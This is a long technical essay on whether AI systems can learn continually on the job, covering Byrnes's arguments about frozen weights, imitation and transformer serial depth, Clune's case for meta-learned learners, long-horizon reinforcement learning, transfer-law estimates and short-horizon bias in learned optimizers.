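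Rohin then proposed that a system could keep new concepts in an external memory, or in the internal state of a very large recurrent network. He and Byrnes disagreed about whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without editing its own weights after training. Rohin thought it could, with developers updating the weights between deployments lasting days or longer, and would have been surprised if constant editing were many orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes compared the problem to learning bicycle repair. A mechanic learns thousands of connected facts about how a loose chain looks, feels and sounds, and remembers the right one when needed. Byrnes doubted that notes or a recurrent state could organise knowledge so well, and expected a system to miss more and more relevant facts as the notes or state grew.

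An example in *Prosaic Continual Learning* helps separate this from the question of space. It describes a model with a window of a million tokens, doing tasks that each use about 500,000 tokens and leave about 1,000 tokens of new memories. The other half of the window would hold the memories from about 500 such tasks. The model could work for quite a while before running out of room, but Byrnes asks whether it could think with 500 sets of notes as fluently as with what it learned in training.

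Another commenter questioned the assumption that weights stay frozen. A trained learner might eventually change its own weights, using an update rule that reinforcement learning had shaped, much as evolution shaped the rules by which synapses change. The system would still have two learning procedures, but the trained one could store its results in the weights, which would be a better place for them than activations.

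Another commenter agreed that slow progress in meta-learning was evidence against training the whole thing, but only modest evidence. They estimated that it might take around 10³³ operations with foreseeable algorithms, where one might earlier have guessed 10²⁸. The higher figure falls between the one-second and one-hour rows of Cotra's calculation, so the training would be extremely expensive but not impossible. This seems a fair reading of the argument about solving the problem twice, which gives developers a reason to prefer one procedure but doesn't show that a second one can't be trained.

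Byrnes also expects a learner found by search to run slowly. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices. If the learner needs to sort a list or look something up in memory, and nobody knew this in advance, the search has to build those operations out of matrix multiplications. Engineers who understood the algorithm would use the chip's own instructions, and Byrnes thinks their version could be orders of magnitude faster. A commenter replied that a well-chosen network could run practically any algorithm people care about with far less than a tenfold slowdown. Neither figure comes from a measurement. The slowdown matters less for an agent that can write a sorting program and run it.

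### Imitating a learner

In 2026 Byrnes turned to imitation, which is how a language model learns when it trains to predict what a person wrote next. His example uses a deep Q network, a type of system that learned to play Atari games in 2013. It estimates how much reward will follow each possible move and adjusts its weights when the estimates turn out wrong. Suppose a deep Q network learns the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play, while a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trains to predict its next move at each step. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play.

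The deep Q network might keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in the record, but Byrnes doesn't think the transformer would. The deep Q network updates its weights by a rule of the form wₜ₊₁ = U(wₜ, eₜ), where wₜ is the weights at step t, eₜ is what happens at that step, and U is the update. To choose the move the network would make at step t, the transformer has to work out the effect of wₜ from the history e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, while its own weights stay fixed. After a million steps, it would have to reproduce a million updates in its activations.

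With unlimited computing power, Solomonoff induction could imitate a deep Q network as it learns. This theoretical method of prediction considers every possible computer program, favours the shorter ones, and drops those that the evidence contradicts, so it would find the network's own program and could run it onward. Training a transformer searches only the programs that one network can express with different weights, and settles on the closest match. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, changing real weights, which means running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

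Byrnes draws the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, because its training data contains plenty of writing by people at both stages. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to simulate years of his work in a field missing from the data.

Commenters questioned how much the imitator has to reproduce. One suggested that because U is the same at every step, a model with the right kind of recurrent state might learn the rule once and apply it indefinitely. Another reported training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a very easy case, since the strategy only requires tracking how often each machine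 has been tried and how well it has paid. Byrnes argues that in more ambitious experiments, the imitators copied their teachers' strategies without learning how to learn.

Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could, in principle, use them to store and update another algorithm's billion weights. He strongly doubts that training would ever find such a solution, or that it would run without many orders of magnitude of overhead. For recurrent networks, his argument therefore rests on the claims about search and efficiency that he made in 2021, and no longer depends much on the weights being frozen.

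Some commenters defended imitation. One argued that Byrnes was describing models that imitate people badly, and that a faithful enough imitator would learn as people do. Byrnes asked what would update such a system's weights, and toward what objective. If a human-written rule keeps updating the weights while the system is in use, then even if the system imitates people, people have supplied its learning mechanism.

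Another commenter sketched a hybrid that plays a board game. The model looks several moves ahead, writes out a better estimate of the position, and then updates its weights by learning to predict that estimate. Byrnes counts training a model on its own output as genuine continual learning, because the code keeps changing the weights. But he doubts that language models could develop useful new concepts this way without outside help.

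### A textbook for a model that has never met linear algebra

In Byrnes's best-known example from the 2026 discussion, developers remove linear algebra, and everything that came from it, from a language model's training data, then put a linear algebra textbook in the model's context window. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the book doesn't answer, or build on the subject.

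His reason is the way a transformer processes text. Each token goes through a fixed stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. At every layer, the model can combine what it has computed so far about this token with what the layer below computed about earlier tokens. Information moves up the stack and forward through the text, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) depends on first understanding matrices and what it means to multiply by one. If each of these ideas takes several layers to process, the model may run out of layers before it can process the later ideas in the chapter.

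A human student also has to learn the ideas in order, but her brain changes as she reads. After a few weeks, she easily understands a sentence about matrices that once looked like nonsense, and she can spend her effort on the next idea.

This limit on how many steps can follow one another in a single pass is often called serial depth. One commenter argued that a transformer with D layers can carry out only about D steps of gradient descent in a pass, however long the text is. Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates. Theorists have studied related limits, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that most of this work fixes the number of layers and lets the text grow without limit, whereas real models have a maximum context length. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of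 that length, so that doubling the length adds only a fixed number of layers, transformers can solve two important problems. These results don't settle how many layers it takes to absorb a new idea, but they suggest that a little extra depth can help more than the usual theory implies.

A commenter, Alex, replied that the limit applies to one pass, and a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes. The model can compute a result in its late layers, write it out, and read it in its early layers on the next pass. With 96 layers and 10,000 written tokens, the longest possible chain has 960,000 steps. The model also stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them when it processes later ones. Alex thought these stored results could serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

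Byrnes answered that whatever the model writes only makes the textbook longer. On every pass, he argued, the same weights process the whole text "with fresh eyes", and the model has only that pass to understand it. He thought no text could explain eigenvectors to this model in one pass, not even the notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped to invent matrices. Another commenter added that the stored results available to the earliest layers contain almost no context, and that each new token compresses a rich internal state into one item from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits.

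Alex's reply defeats any strict limit on the number of steps, and Byrnes grants that a model could follow written instructions to imitate any computer without understanding what it was doing. How much a model can take in from a good explanation in one pass is still an empirical question. The model can build on the idea of a matrix if a well-written paragraph lets its early layers treat a matrix as a familiar object, but it will stall if every pass has to rebuild the idea from its parts. Byrnes cites signs of stalling, such as models struggling with unusual private codebases, but those failures could have other causes, and newer models may not share them.

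Alex suggested that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write such paragraphs by rewarding it for producing analogies suited to its own early layers, trying several explanations, and noticing when one isn't working. Another commenter expected longer rollouts to increase the pressure to learn within a single rollout. Alex admitted that current models are bad at this, that pretraining may not give them the necessary machinery, and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to build it, so people might need to design learning algorithms deliberately. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a similar reason for doubt: in-context learning probably rearranges representations the model already has.

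The two may disagree less about the near future. Alex thinks AI research could become fully automated without AI systems learning this deeply, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts and plenty of easy discoveries left. Byrnes makes a similar point about software tasks that take a person eight hours. He says someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

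Changing the architecture would remove the bottleneck more directly. One commenter imagined feeding the final layer's output for the previous token into the first layer, so that a complicated idea would not have to pass through a single written word. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes full-bandwidth transformers, which can keep feeding such hidden state back into themselves across a whole context window. The same commenter raised the possible objection that the first layer's fixed weights would still be unable to process new concepts. Their answer was that those weights would only need to contain a learning rule, while the understanding built up in the activations. That seems right, and Byrnes's own analogy supports it, since the human genome contains no linear algebra either.

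### How far the arguments reach

Byrnes draws a broader conclusion than the title of his 2026 essay suggests. He thinks no form of meta-learning, including training with reinforcement learning, will produce a real continual learner. Some of his arguments do not support a conclusion that broad.

Some of these arguments apply only to pure imitation. A model trained to match its teacher's next move is not rewarded for finding a better one, so nothing in its training favours continuing to improve after the teacher's record ends. Reinforcement learning scores the result, so a model can score higher by surpassing every example in its data.

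The serial-depth argument applies to transformers with frozen weights, though less strictly if they can write at length. It doesn't apply to a recurrent network that carries a large state forward, or to a system that changes its weights during use. This holds whether people or gradient descent produced the update rule.

Byrnes's arguments about the difficulty of training apply to trained learners of every kind. Long tests are slow, a model that already knows a lot gains less from learning, and a search may need a lot of information to find a good rule. The claim that one must run a learning algorithm for millions of steps adds little to these arguments, because a trained learner only needs to learn well by some method of its own, not reproduce a deep Q network's updates. It would still have to run that method for a long time, and the outer loop would have to check that the method kept working.

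People who design a mechanism by hand also need some long tests, but they can work out why a single run failed and test the explanation on something small. This advantage helps only if they can think of a good mechanism. Byrnes acknowledges that if writing one were impossible, or took hundreds of years, automated search would be the default route, even at a cost of trillions of dollars. He expects it to be much easier, and thinks researchers in neuroscience and AI may well manage it in the coming decades.

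## The case that training can produce the mechanism

Byrnes expects people to write a good learning mechanism before an automated search finds one. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, made the opposite bet, though with high uncertainty. He proposed building AI-generating algorithms, which would learn as much of an AI system as possible, including how the system learns.

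Developers could try to produce a learning mechanism with gradient descent in two ways. They could train a system over the long periods in which it has to learn, so that better ways of learning earn higher scores. Or they could train it on short tasks and rely on the resulting mechanism to keep working for months. Both approaches assume that gradient descent can shape a learning mechanism that nobody has designed by hand.

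### The record of learned components

Clune thought designing an intelligent system by hand was harder than it looked, because people would have to invent its parts and then make them work together. He listed more than fifty candidate parts, including kinds of memory, methods of exploration and efficient continual learning, and said the list was far from complete. A part that works well with one component may work badly with another. The most ambitious combinations he mentioned had used only about six to thirteen parts.

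He also saw a pattern in the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power for the algorithm to learn the detectors too, and the resulting systems performed better and suited a wider range of tasks. Speech recognition and translation went the same way. Clune expected that the hand-designed parts of learning systems would also be replaced by learned ones. He proposed searching for network architectures, training the learning algorithms themselves, and generating training environments automatically.

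A trained learning algorithm can keep information in its connections as well as in temporary activations. Clune and his colleagues built networks in which each connection has a fixed part, set by the outer loop, and a part that changes while the network is in use. The changing part grows stronger when the units it connects are active together. People design this type of connection, and gradient descent trains the network to use it.

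The pattern Clune describes is real, but it is better evidence that training can produce a system's knowledge than that it can produce the system's way of learning. The features that replaced hand-made edge detectors were learned by gradient descent, which people had written. Learned optimizers are a closer test, and Huang and colleagues report that these optimizers often cannot compete with hand-written ones.

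Clune himself expected hand-built systems to do better in the near to middle term. He admitted that computation and memory limited the complexity and length of the training tasks and the number of outer-loop steps. His bet depends on computing power continuing to grow until those limits matter less.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune also argues that this approach has already worked once. Natural selection favours animals for leaving more offspring, not for learning as such, yet it eventually produced human brains, which can learn linear algebra even though it was no use to early humans.

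*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* finds the same two-level structure in many places. A slow outer process selects on real results, such as death or bankruptcy, and shapes a faster inner process that learns from more frequent signals. The outer process can work with very little information. A company that finds out only whether it went bankrupt gets one bit of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions. Even so, if companies could copy themselves reliably, good decisions would become more common among the survivors, though very slowly.

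Evolution shows that a crude outer loop can produce an excellent learner. It is less clear whether anyone could have the resources to repeat the process, since evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation".

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI training. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he responds to a prediction that training would create an inner learner whose abilities would suddenly start improving much faster, as human civilisation advanced much faster than biological evolution. His objections also bear on whether developers should imitate evolution.

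Pope calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Death then erases nearly everything the brain learned. Pope argues that no sensible developer would use computing power this way, because one large training run gives better results than millions of small runs with slightly different designs.

Pope also credits culture with much of what people achieved. Human brains changed very little during the period when human abilities grew fastest, but people became able to pass on more of what they had learned. He calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. If he is right, much of the apparent power of the human learning algorithm comes from the quality of the material it learns from.

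Pope's last objection comes from experiments with two-level training. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent will adapt a network to a new task. He says that MAML used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one, and that later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Good general-purpose features apparently mattered more for those tasks than new learning did.

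These are strong objections to using evolution as a forecast, but they don't refute the existence proof. Pope's own account relies on brains learning far faster than the process that built them. However, a developer can avoid much of evolution's waste, because the company assistant can start with a pretrained model's knowledge and its successor can inherit its notes.

Gradient descent also learns more from each lifetime than evolution does, because it can adjust every weight after a single rollout. Calculating those adjustments takes roughly as much computation as running the model through the rollout a few more times. An outer loop could therefore allow millions of inner steps per update without the vast imbalance in computing power that Pope finds implausible. A difficulty remains in reinforcement learning, where a single score may be the only feedback on all those steps.

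The MAML result is more troubling for anyone who wants to train a learning mechanism, because gradient descent does not push the network toward one if it can do its tasks without learning.

### Why longer rollouts reward learning

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example of a task that does require learning. A network repeatedly runs through a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm, and the reward occasionally switches sides at random. If the network trains on separate, shuffled attempts, each side has the reward half the time, and the network learns nothing better than guessing. It can learn to change sides after a few failures if it trains on a long sequence of attempts and can remember earlier ones, because that rule is only visible across more than one attempt.

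The same should apply to the assistant. Suppose that studying a company's accounts takes as long as processing 20 invoices and makes every later invoice 10% faster. Studying then saves time overall only if more than 200 invoices follow. In a rollout of 50 invoices, an assistant that studies will finish later than one that starts work immediately, so reinforcement learning will discourage studying. In a rollout of 1,000 invoices, studying saves the time of 80 invoices overall, so reinforcement learning will encourage it without anyone having to tell the assistant to study or how to do it.

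For this to work, the invoices in one rollout must have something in common that the assistant doesn't already know. If every rollout used the same company, gradient descent could put that company's habits directly into the weights, so the developer needs many different companies. More generally, Clune points out that meta-learning moves the work from designing learning algorithms to designing environments, so he also wants to automate environment design.

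The assistant must also try studying occasionally, or there will be nothing to reward. One commenter in an online discussion of reinforcement learning argued that training becomes hopeless when successful attempts are very unlike what the model usually does. A developer might have to sample a million attempts of a million tokens each to find one success. Clune describes an extreme version of this problem, in which someone tries to breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. Every bacterium fails, so the scores can't be used to choose which ones to breed. A curriculum can help if it starts with tasks the model sometimes gets right.

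Long rollouts also provide little information for the computation they use. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers attempts of more than a million tokens that are marked only as successes or failures. Each result supplies less than one bit, and the article estimates that reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* cites a theoretical bound on how much reward a learner misses while it is still learning. The bound grows with the 3/2 power of the task's length, so it becomes 1,000 times larger when a task becomes 100 times longer. However, such bounds often apply to simple learners that start with no useful knowledge.

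That low rate of information may be tolerable if most of the learning mechanism already exists. If pretraining has given a model all the necessary skills, long rollouts only have to teach it when to study, what to write down and when to reread its notes. If that took a few thousand bits, a few thousand attempts could supply them in the ideal case, using a few billion tokens. Real training would need more, because chance affects every result and many attempts teach the same lesson.

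Epoch AI notes that larger context windows allow longer rollouts, which removes one practical obstacle. But they don't make scores more frequent. In AI research, for example, it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. *What comes next with reinforcement learning* connects training on very long episodes with continual learning. It says such training needs major discoveries and better infrastructure, not just more scaling of current methods, which mostly reward a model for one interaction at a time.

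### Mostly short training, with a little at full length

A developer can reduce training compute by saving long rollouts for the end. In Cotra's formula, compute depends on the average horizon across all of the training data. If a fraction f of the data points last a year (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) and the rest last one second, the average is about 1 + (3.2 × 10⁷ × f) seconds. If one data point in 32 million lasts a year, the average is two seconds, so the year-long data points only double the total compute. Cotra's example of a transformative model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, so about 20 million of them could last a year, if developers could find suitable environments for that much practice.

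This average-horizon argument fits how developers already train language models. Next-word prediction may also teach models to learn over longer spans than its immediate feedback suggests. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens with a context window of 2,048, or about 150 million full windows. Some words near the end of a window are much easier to predict if the model has learned something from the beginning. The model therefore learns to use distant information even though each prediction is scored immediately.

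Two people debating Cotra's forecast in an online forum disagreed about what this implied. One thought that human brains might have an effective horizon of about a second because they update constantly. The other replied that horizon length is a property of the task, regardless of which algorithm learns it. Both accepted that most training could be short-horizon, with a little long-horizon training afterwards, but they left open how much long-horizon training would still be needed.

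### An estimate from a transfer law

One forum commenter tried to calculate the answer using *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which measured how much pretraining on English text helped models that later trained on Python code. The law is:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of training data for the new task, and N is the number of parameters. D_T is the amount of extra data for that task that would make up for not pretraining, so a model trained from scratch on D_F + D_T performs as well as a pretrained model trained on D_F.

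The commenter imagined a short task that needs 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹³ data points, and took the cost of training on it as one unit. Training directly on a task with a horizon ten million times longer would cost 10⁷ units. A developer could save money by pretraining on the short task and relying on transfer for nearly all of the 10¹³ data points that the long task needs.

At the original size, the model doesn't transfer enough. The commenter therefore made it c times larger, which raises the cost of pretraining to c^1.8 units. One factor of c pays for running the larger model, and c^0.8 pays for its additional data. Setting D_T to 10¹³ and solving the law for D_F gives 7.74 × 10¹⁷ × c^−2.1 long data points, so a larger model needs fewer of them. The commenter then minimised this total:

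c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−2.1

Total compute is lowest when the model is 1,163 times larger, falling from 10⁷ to about 6 × 10⁵ units. At that size, the model needs about 3% of the original number of long data points. The commenter had expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude, so a reduction of a little over one hardly changed their forecast.

But the calculation appears to leave out the extra compute that the larger model also needs to run on long data points. Including it adds another factor of c to the last term, so the total becomes c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−1.1, which has a very different minimum.

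| | Original calculation | With the larger model's full running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best increase in model size | 1,163 times | About 10,600 times |
| Total cost in units | 600,000 | About 47 million |
| Compared with direct training at 10 million units | About 17 times cheaper | Almost 5 times more expensive |

With the correction, making the model larger to avoid long training isn't worthwhile. Neither version accounts for the possibility that a larger model needs less data to reach the same performance.

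The commenter said from the start that the calculation was bogus. There is no reason to expect the constants for English and Python to apply to short and long tasks, and the law may not hold for models of this size. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho report a meta-analysis in which performance on downstream tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

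The estimate is most useful for showing how much the average-horizon argument assumes. The argument works only if long data points make up perhaps one in tens of millions of all training data, while the commenter's figures put their share at about one in 10,000. Transfer from short tasks to long ones could be far better than transfer from English to Python, especially if the long task mostly combines skills the model already has, but someone would have to measure this.

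### Long tasks as chains of short ones

The right skills might also carry over from short tasks, so a model could become much better at long tasks without ever training on one. If a task has k steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing without a mistake is p^k. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%, and the length at which the model succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* uses this idea to argue that small gains on short benchmarks may justify large increases in training cost.

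*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) also treats long tasks as sequences of steps. Ududec, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied this approach to METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and found that it captured patterns across models that METR's original analysis had missed, although it didn't explain the differences between tasks.

This helps explain how a system could work for a long time. It explains less about how the system could improve as it works, because p is the same at every step. An assistant that learns well should be more accurate in month six than in month one. Mistakes in learning also cause later mistakes. If the assistant misunderstands an approval rule in its first week and records the mistake in its notes, it may get hundreds of later steps wrong.

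Short feedback loops can help with learning itself if someone can find good early signs of later success. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 DeepMind system for playing capture the flag in a video game. Within each match, agents learned from frequent rewards for events such as taking a flag, but an agent could collect these rewards while its team lost. An outer process therefore compared 30 agents by their results in whole matches and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations included changes to the reward an agent received for each event, so match results shaped the rewards that agents learned from.

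The developer could likewise grade the assistant's notes every week and use the occasional six-month result to adjust the grading. This would still require some six-month results, but perhaps far fewer than training on them alone.

### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes a more ambitious form of transfer as the AI laboratories' current research bet. The laboratories train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, across thousands of varied environments. They hope the models will develop a general ability to keep making progress on unfamiliar problems for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity.

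On this view, how well a model learns within each session matters much more than how efficiently it was trained. Patel says models are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If six months of work could fit into the context window, the model might not need to change its weights.

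Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended much of this view in an interview that Patel published in 2026 as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei compared reinforcement learning to the early days of language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of text, much of it fiction, and generalised poorly. GPT-2 generalised better after training on a much broader selection of text from the internet. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relationship between them, though nobody had trained it to do that. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise better too as it spread from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks.

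Amodei also answered the complaint that people need far less training, arguing that a person's brain starts with structure provided by evolution, while a language model starts with random weights. He places pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. This comparison makes the amount of training models need less surprising, but it doesn't show that in-context learning can do everything a person's long-term learning does. Amodei described in-context learning as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with learning on the job.

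Still, Amodei thought it might be enough, since a million tokens could represent days or weeks of human reading. He said that engineers using Anthropic's coding models rarely complained that a model hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could read the code it needed. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, since a codebase already records much of what a newcomer has to learn. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes, and very little of that is written down.

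When Patel asked about contexts long enough to hold six months of experience, Amodei answered, "This isn't a research problem. This is an engineering and inference problem." Developers would have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them. Patel mentioned reports that models get worse when their contexts become very long. Amodei said that if a developer trains a model at a short context length and serves it to users at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations".

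The engineering problem could be large. Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older open model that stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context. At that rate, a context of 100 million tokens would take 32 terabytes, more than 200 times the memory of the model's weights. Newer designs can compress these results or use only some of them, and Patel doesn't regard architecture as the main obstacle.

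Patel is more concerned about what Amodei's answer implies. He asks why many short office tasks should teach models to build a business from nothing if models get worse beyond the length they trained at. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can use, which is different from the delay before its output is scored. A developer can train a model on very long documents while scoring every word immediately. Still, Amodei's remedy is to train at the longer length, which shows that he doesn't count on transfer from shorter lengths to solve the problem.

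Patel's other doubts concern what a model could learn even with an enormous context window. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts in the world and sees what happens. He calls it an open empirical question whether endless practice in simulated environments could prepare a model to advise Lyndon Johnson on winning a Senate seat in 1948, or to build SpaceX from $100 million in 2002.

If the model did become that capable over a long session, it would lose its new abilities at the end unless something transferred them to its weights. Patel doubts that an ever-growing record of the past is a good substitute for that transfer. People keep a few general lessons from their work rather than a word-for-word memory of every day, and this compression seems to help them apply what they know to new cases. Amodei thinks AI could have most of its economic effect without this kind of learning, but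 said Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

### Where the two positions part

Supporters of direct training and supporters of transfer disagree about whether the months after the assistant's first week require skills that a week of training would never reward, though they can agree about everything it learns to do in that first week.

After a week, an assistant that keeps notes has a few pages, nearly all of them current. After six months it has thousands, including old prices and instructions from people who have left. An assistant trained only on one-week tasks has never gained anything by deleting a note. Training it directly on long tasks would eventually reward it for keeping its notes in order. If it relied on transfer from short tasks instead, the habit would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from human writing about filing and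 record-keeping in its pretraining data.

A developer could imitate part of the long task with a short one by giving the assistant six months of somebody else's notes and an afternoon's work. This would teach the assistant to search a large, untidy record and notice what is out of date. It would teach the assistant much less about what to write down, because the benefit of a good note may come months after it is written.

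The two approaches would also fail in different ways. Direct training might be able to find an excellent mechanism, but the developer could run out of money or environments first. A mechanism from short training could score very well on every test the developer can afford and then stop improving in its third month, without any sign of this in the earlier scores.

Many practical methods fall between these positions. Developers can chain short problems together, so that each answer becomes part of the next question, and lengthen the chain as the model improves. *Reasoning Cache* has the model repeatedly summarise its work and continue from the summary, which makes a long problem resemble a series of short ones. Huang and colleagues' training method for learned optimizers shifts compute from redundant short runs to the longer runs where the optimizers fail. In each case, the amount of long training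 depends on how well short training transfers to longer tasks.

A fair comparison would give two copies of the same model the same additional compute. One would train only on week-long jobs, while the other would use a small share of its compute on jobs lasting three months. The developer would test both on six-month jobs at unfamiliar companies. If they improved equally in the later months, transfer from the week-long jobs would have been enough for those jobs. If only the second kept improving, the developer would have some idea of how much the longer training helped.

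## Whether a useful training signal survives a long learning process

Training an assistant on three-month jobs is only worthwhile if the developer can work out from each result how to change the learning mechanism. A long learning process can make this hard even with plenty of compute. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in learned optimizers, which replace hand-written update rules. An optimizer works over thousands of steps, and researchers can rerun those steps exactly, so experiments are much cheaper than with an agent at a company.

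### Differentiating through the whole process

Suppose the inner loop has N steps. Let φₜ be what the learner has learned after step t, eₜ the experience at that step, and ω the learning mechanism. Each step computes

φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, eₜ; ω)

and the outer objective is the loss at the end, L(ω) = ℓ(φ_N), averaged over many tasks. (Some researchers use the average loss along the way instead.) The mechanism acts at every step, and each action affects the result through all the steps after it. The chain rule therefore gives a sum with one term for each step k from 1 to N:

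dL/dω = Σₖ ℓ′(φ_N) · J_N · J_N₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ · Bₖ

Bₖ is the direct effect of ω on step k. Jₜ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change in φₜ₋₁ changes φₜ. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) derives the general form of this sum and applies it to recurrent networks, physics simulations and learned optimizers.

Backpropagation computes the sum from the last step to the first, so it needs every intermediate φₜ. If φ is a network with a billion weights at four bytes each, storing every φₜ over 10,000 steps takes 40 terabytes. Storing only some of the states and recomputing the others makes the memory proportional to √N but requires more computation. Each update of the outer loop also requires running all N steps forward and then back.

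The product of Jacobians is a more basic difficulty. In the simplest case, ω is a single learning rate α and the inner loop is gradient descent on a curve with curvature h, so each Jacobian is the number 1 − αh. If that number is 1.01, the product over 1,000 steps is about 21,000, and over 10,000 steps it is about 10⁴³. If it is 0.99, the product over 10,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the mechanism's early actions have almost no effect on the gradient.

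A vanishing gradient can be accurate, because an early choice sometimes makes no difference to the result. An exploding gradient is seldom useful even when it is accurate. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, trained a small network for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began almost identically but ended with drastically different networks. When tiny changes have such large effects, the outer loss has near-cliffs, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to what a slightly larger change would do.

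### Truncation

The usual remedy is to split the N steps into windows of K steps. The outer loop backpropagates through one window, updates ω and moves on to the next. Memory then grows with K instead of N, and no product has more than K factors. But the gradient is biased because it leaves out the effects of a choice in one window on later windows.

Averaging over more windows does not remove the bias. In another 2018 experiment, Metz and colleagues used truncated gradients to tune the learning rate of Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer, over 10,000 inner steps. They started close to the best learning rate, but with short windows the outer loop moved away from it, and the sum of the truncated gradients tended to point opposite to the true gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more did much better.

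*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why the error so often favours small steps. This short-horizon bias appears in a model simple enough to work out by hand.

### A worked example with two directions

Imagine the loss as a valley that is steep from side to side and slopes gently along its length. Let x be the distance from the lowest point across the valley, where the curvature is 1, and y the distance along it, where the curvature is 0.01. The loss above its minimum is

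½x² + ½(0.01)y²

Real training estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, which adds noise. For simplicity, suppose that all the noise is in the steep direction and has a variance of 1. With step size α, one step of gradient descent changes the average of x² and the value of y as follows:

average x² ← (1 − α)² × average x² + α²

y ← (1 − 0.01α) × y

The learner starts at x = 0 and y = 10, where the loss is 0.5 and comes entirely from the shallow direction. After one step, the expected loss is ½α² + ½(1 − 0.01α)². The step size that minimises it is almost exactly 0.01. A larger step would make faster progress along the valley, but the noise would push the learner further up the steep sides, and after one step this would raise the loss far more than the extra progress would lower it.

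| Steps taken | Loss with step size 0.01 | Loss with step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| 500 | 0.455 | 0.170 |

From about step 42, the larger step size gives the lower loss. By step 500, nearly all its remaining loss is jitter in the steep direction, which a smaller step size can quickly remove. Another 50 steps at 0.05 bring the loss down to 0.017, while the learner that used 0.01 throughout is still at 0.450. An outer loop that chose the best step size before every step would do little better than that learner, because it would never choose one above 0.02.

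In this example, a step size of 0.5 would already score better than 0.01 on a 100-step objective. Neural networks can have much shallower directions, though. If the shallow curvature were 0.0001 and y started at 100, the starting loss would be the same, but a step size of 0.5 would need about 4,000 steps to reach a lower loss than the step size that is best after one step. An outer loop that evaluated the learner after 100 steps would still pick a tiny step size.

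Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy problem with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the loss was 4.25 with a schedule chosen to minimise the final loss, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 63.86 with the schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead. The first schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the losses in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then reduced it.

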